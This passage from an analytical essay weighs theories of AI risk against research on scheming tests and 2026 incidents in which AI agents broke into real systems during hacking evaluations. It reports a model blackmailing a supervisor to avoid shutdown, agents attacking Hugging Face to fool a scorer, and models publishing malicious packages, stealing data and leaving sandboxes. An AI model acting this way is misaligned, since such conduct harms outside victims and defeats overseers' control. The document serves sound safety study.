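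Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the paperclip maximiser is a poor model of the systems we are likely to get, and all three views need some adjustment.

But the measure has a serious weakness, which is that it doesn't show whether an agent's behaviour within a run served a goal. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 99 runs out of 100 and tries to seize power in the other one. If we score a good run as 1 and a bad run as 0, the error is 0.01, of which bias² accounts for 0.0001 and variance for 0.0099. The agent's error-incoherence is therefore 0.99, however carefully it planned its one attempt. An agent that tried to seize power in half of its runs would score only 0.5, so the measure rates the safer agent as less coherent.

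*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* similarly objects that a very capable model with hardly any error could count as highly incoherent, so the measure can't rule out the model pursuing a goal of its own. A reply on behalf of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. It also accepted that some of the team's writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially of superintelligence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion even if we accept its definitions.

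Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, also rejected the criticism that the paper ignores AIs that scheme. He argued that scheming would show up as bias, because the AI would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. This is true if the AI schemes in nearly every run, but if it waits for an opportunity that arises in only one run out of 100, its scheming would show up almost entirely as variance.

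The paper is less damaging to the objective view than its title suggests. Hägele and colleagues think the training objectives for their tasks had no serious flaws. They worry that where an objective is flawed, the resulting bias would make up most of the remaining error as models become more capable and other errors shrink. They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its actions, because it can't undo one and try again. But it could compare several plans before acting, so a stronger search might also make its behaviour more consistent.

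### Goals or role-play?

A more general objection is that such tests show how models respond to a story, but little about what they would do otherwise. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, many people took this for the beginning of grammar. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs.

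Summerfield and colleagues think researchers may be prompting AI models in a similar way. In one well-known test, a Claude model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. But the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, since we can infer little from the performance about what the actor wants or would do off stage.

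They also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the cover story used in an experiment. If a model were told to recommend one dessert but had information that another was better, it might waver between them, and nobody would be alarmed. A model told both to finish its maths problems and to shut down may be wavering similarly. They accept that the criticism doesn't apply equally to every study, and that AI scheming may still be a real danger.

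Researchers who ran some of the tests have replied that the tests have different purposes. A stress test needs to find only one case of misbehaviour to refute the claim that a model never misbehaves. They agree that estimating how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use requires proper controls. They also accept that models may be playing characters, but think this makes the characters' goals important. People usually meet the default assistant character, and if it has bad goals, it hardly matters whether the underlying model shares them. Anthropic treated misbehaviour in its own tests, which used fictional scenarios, as a reason to improve its safety training, which seems sensible whether or not the models were acting.

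The objection weakens some experiments more than others. Google DeepMind found that in 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, the model had considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of 1,680 transcripts showed clear signs that a model suspected a test, and in 10 of those the agent took no short cut. The true number could be higher, because models may suspect a test without writing it down.

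The possibility that a model is playing a role also casts less doubt on comparisons between versions of a task than on overall rates. Even if agents in *Instrumental Choices* were playing a busy office worker, they still stopped taking short cuts when these were no longer useful. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) takes another approach, looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions that a bias towards its own survival would explain. A dramatic story could make a model sound menacing, but inconsistency between matching decisions is harder to attribute to the story alone.

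The final-round test in *Beyond Mimicry* remains vulnerable because it relies on telling the model that the game is ending. This adds a sentence to the scenario, but we have no independent evidence that it shortened the model's planning horizon.

### The cells nobody has filled

The top left cell of the table has the most support, based on the effect of how cheating was framed in training, the effect of instructions on shutdown, and the differences between models. To test the other two cells in the top row, researchers would need to change the values of an agent that searches powerfully and cares about the distant future, then see whether it still seeks power. None of these experiments used an agent known to have both traits.

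In the middle row, overoptimisation experiments have tested the first two cells, but only for bad answers and similar failures. Whether more search leads to power-seeking on short tasks is largely open. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) comes close to this question by comparing checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3, which are copies saved during training. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as whether a maths answer is right.) Another model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for signs of unrequested goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, an assistant organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend and may disrupt it. But more training can change a model's goals as well as its skill at finding plans, so comparing checkpoints can't isolate the effect of search. The replies also show only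 what a model says it would do.

The bottom row has the largest gaps. MONA showed that a shorter training horizon reduces cheating that takes several steps, and agents did not resist shutdown after finishing a task. Neither result shows whether an agent would stop gathering money or computers if later outcomes did not count. Testing the first two cells would require a short-sighted agent with a bad objective or a very strong search, and with a dangerous action available to it, like the missile-defence system described earlier.

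*CEO-Bench* (2026) varied how long outcomes count by asking models to run a simulated company and maximise its cash over either 500 days or 50. In principle, researchers could use a test like this to see whether agents with more time spend a larger share of it acquiring power whose benefits come late. But the benchmark measured profit, and none of the models tested over 50 days finished with more cash than it started with, so they are poor subjects for studying what agents would do with more time.

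## What do the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show about the three views?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several real organisations while trying to finish test exercises. They had many hours or days to work and a way onto the internet. These break-ins test the three views less cleanly than an experiment would, because nobody varied one part of the agents while holding the others fixed. But investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, and in some cases they reran part of a break-in with one detail changed.

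### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret text, called the flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages.

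In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release.

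Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they didn't need Hugging Face to get the answers. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed that a scorer would check the record of each run and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in any way other than the intended one. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they were hoping to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

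Investigators used AI to help classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but didn't have time to check the classifications closely. An agent could have several motives. They found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

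OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared. They could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

### The break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July. Anthropic analysed them in detail and added a fourth in its September alignment assessment. In each case, a Claude model was looking for a flag in a fictional company's systems. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

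- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that inspect new packages, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.
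- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target, decided that the internet was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work, so it carried on and broke into somebody else's machine. It tried to give up seven more times.

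The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports a separate incident in its own tests, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Here the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

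### Harmless goals and missing limits

Each of these tasks would have been complete once the agent found a single piece of text. Nobody asked the agents to maximise anything or to cause harm outside the exercise. The cases therefore count against the idea that an agent needs a malign or unbounded goal to do damage, as does the earlier example of the agent whose goal was exactly 32 paperclips.

The break-ins don't count against the milder claim that objectives are dangerous because of what they leave out. An agent that wants only a pass from the scorer has no reason to care about Hugging Face's property. ExploitGym's instructions restricted how agents could obtain the flag, but many agents treated this rule as an obstacle to get round. Whatever drove them was closer to "get a passing score" than to the task as written, so this is a case of reward hacking with outside victims.

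The Claude prompts left out more, since none specified which systems were off limits. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 case, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of runs. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model still had the same abilities and time, so the missing prohibition mattered a great deal.

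Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain by unclear instructions. In replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. An agent with a fixed objective would give the rule the same weight in both cases. This looks more like a tendency to continue what it was already doing than like the consistent maximising that all three views assume.

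The agents' beliefs also mattered. During the incident, Mythos 5 rarely showed clear recognition of evidence that it was on the real internet, doing so after only 1% of its actions. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the decision rule, this misjudgement is a fault in E, the agent's estimate of what will follow from a plan. It needn't involve u, P or γ, although a strong desire to finish the task may have skewed the estimate.

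### A very large search that missed the easy answer

The search view explains the scale of the Hugging Face attack well. Agents divided the work, shared what they found and passed on tools. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A safety limit on each agent's search would have missed this, much as a check on each AI's preference horizon would miss a project spread across many AIs.

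Breadth mattered in the Claude cases too, because the configuration mistake let the models carry out plans involving real companies. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. AlphaGo was in the opposite situation, since it searched very hard but could only place stones on a board.

But the OpenAI agents searched badly in one respect. The best plan by their own standard was to submit the flag they already had, and they rejected it because they were wrong about the scorer. Better information would have made them less dangerous to Hugging Face, though no more honest. This doesn't fit the claim that stronger search always brings more danger.

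Internet access was also not enough to cause an attack. Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan and had Mythos 5 and other models choose the next step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of these trials, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. But at a similar point in the research model's case, Opus 5 almost never held back. The models' restraint evidently depended on the situation as well as on their training.

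Giving the model an acceptable way to fail helped. Anthropic replayed the research model's case with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This resembles the result in *Instrumental Choices*, where agents took far more forbidden short cuts when the official route was blocked. The replays support making honest failure worth more to the agent than a break-in, a remedy that belongs to none of the three views.

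### How far ahead were the agents looking?

Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package at about its 67th action and succeeded at about its 1,400th. In between, it tried to open a PyPI account, which required an email address. Signing up for email required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. This illustrates, on a small scale, Omohundro's argument that an agent with almost any goal has a use for money.

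The agent's search for money shows persistence and some planning depth, but it is only weak evidence about the model's preference horizon. An agent that wanted only the flag, and cared about nothing after its run ended, would have had the same reasons to look for money. The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which was long enough for a long detour to help within the run.

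The OpenAI agents provide better evidence because some of them worked for results they would never see. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time left. Others arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their runs had ended. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks or stop running.

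An agent that valued only its own score would have had little reason to do this. These agents may have valued the success of the group, or they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which could explain either. Both explanations concern what the agents valued as well as how far ahead they planned.

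The agents' conduct was also partly selfish. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little time left, and one agent with plenty of time left worried that it would lose its own chance of success by running an experiment. It eventually agreed, reasoning that its "own utility" might already be near zero because it expected the scorer to fail it. Another agent abandoned an experiment after estimating that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own task.

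At least some agents acted on consequences beyond their own run, but they were aiming for a better score in the same evaluation, within days. The records of the break-ins can be explained without assuming that any agent had a goal for next year. They also don't fit well with the popular image of an AI that resists being shut down. An agent that cares about a group of near-identical copies can accept its own shutdown because the others will carry on.

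### Did training make newer models safer?

If search power were the main source of danger, we would expect more capable models to break out more often. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a model works (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

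Two other tests, from Anthropic's September assessment, show a less even improvement.

| Model | Did something severely harmful in a simulated hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox during coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly in the hacking exercise, so part of any improvement since then is a return to normal. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one of which had practised on impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic released the version without this practice because its employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving the practice out a mistake.

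The best evidence that training made the difference comes from comparing versions of the same model. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises of this kind. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and the released model averaged 4.1. In another test, none of eight production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately made the hacking easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill.

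This supports the objective view if "objective" includes what training leads a model to value as well as its instructions. The sandbox figures alone are weaker support, because successive models differ in many ways, including how often they suspect they are being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

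As a rough calculation, suppose that suspicion always stops Mythos 5.2 from leaving its sandbox, and that without suspicion it would leave as often as Mythos 5 did. If suspicion took effect in 43% of scenarios, the rate would fall from 39% to about 22%, so most of the actual fall would need another explanation. If it took effect in 96%, the rate would fall to 1.6%, and suspicion alone could explain the fall. Neither percentage comes from the sandbox test, so we can't tell which is closer to the rate in that test.

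Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models did severe harm only in runs where they had treated the situation as fake in some way. Believing that the victims aren't real gives a model an excuse to behave badly, even though believing that examiners are watching gives it a reason to behave well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' better conduct.

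The excuse that a model thought it was in a simulation shouldn't count for too much. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's incident in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

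### Harm without a bid for lasting power

On the available evidence, none of these cases was an attempt to gain lasting power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. The OpenAI agents did coordinate, and they put great effort into deceiving the scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. The cases are therefore much better evidence about whether an agent pursuing an ordinary task can cause serious harm than about whether an agent would try to take over.

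The break-ins leave the horizon view largely untested, because its central prediction is about agents whose goals lie far enough in the future to make lasting power worth acquiring. The OpenAI agents gathered credentials and access partly because these might be useful later, and on 13 July they obtained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems. Wijk and colleagues don't know how the agents used those rights, if they used them at all. Their investigation covered nothing after that day, although agents later broke into more of OpenAI's systems. By agreement, it also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
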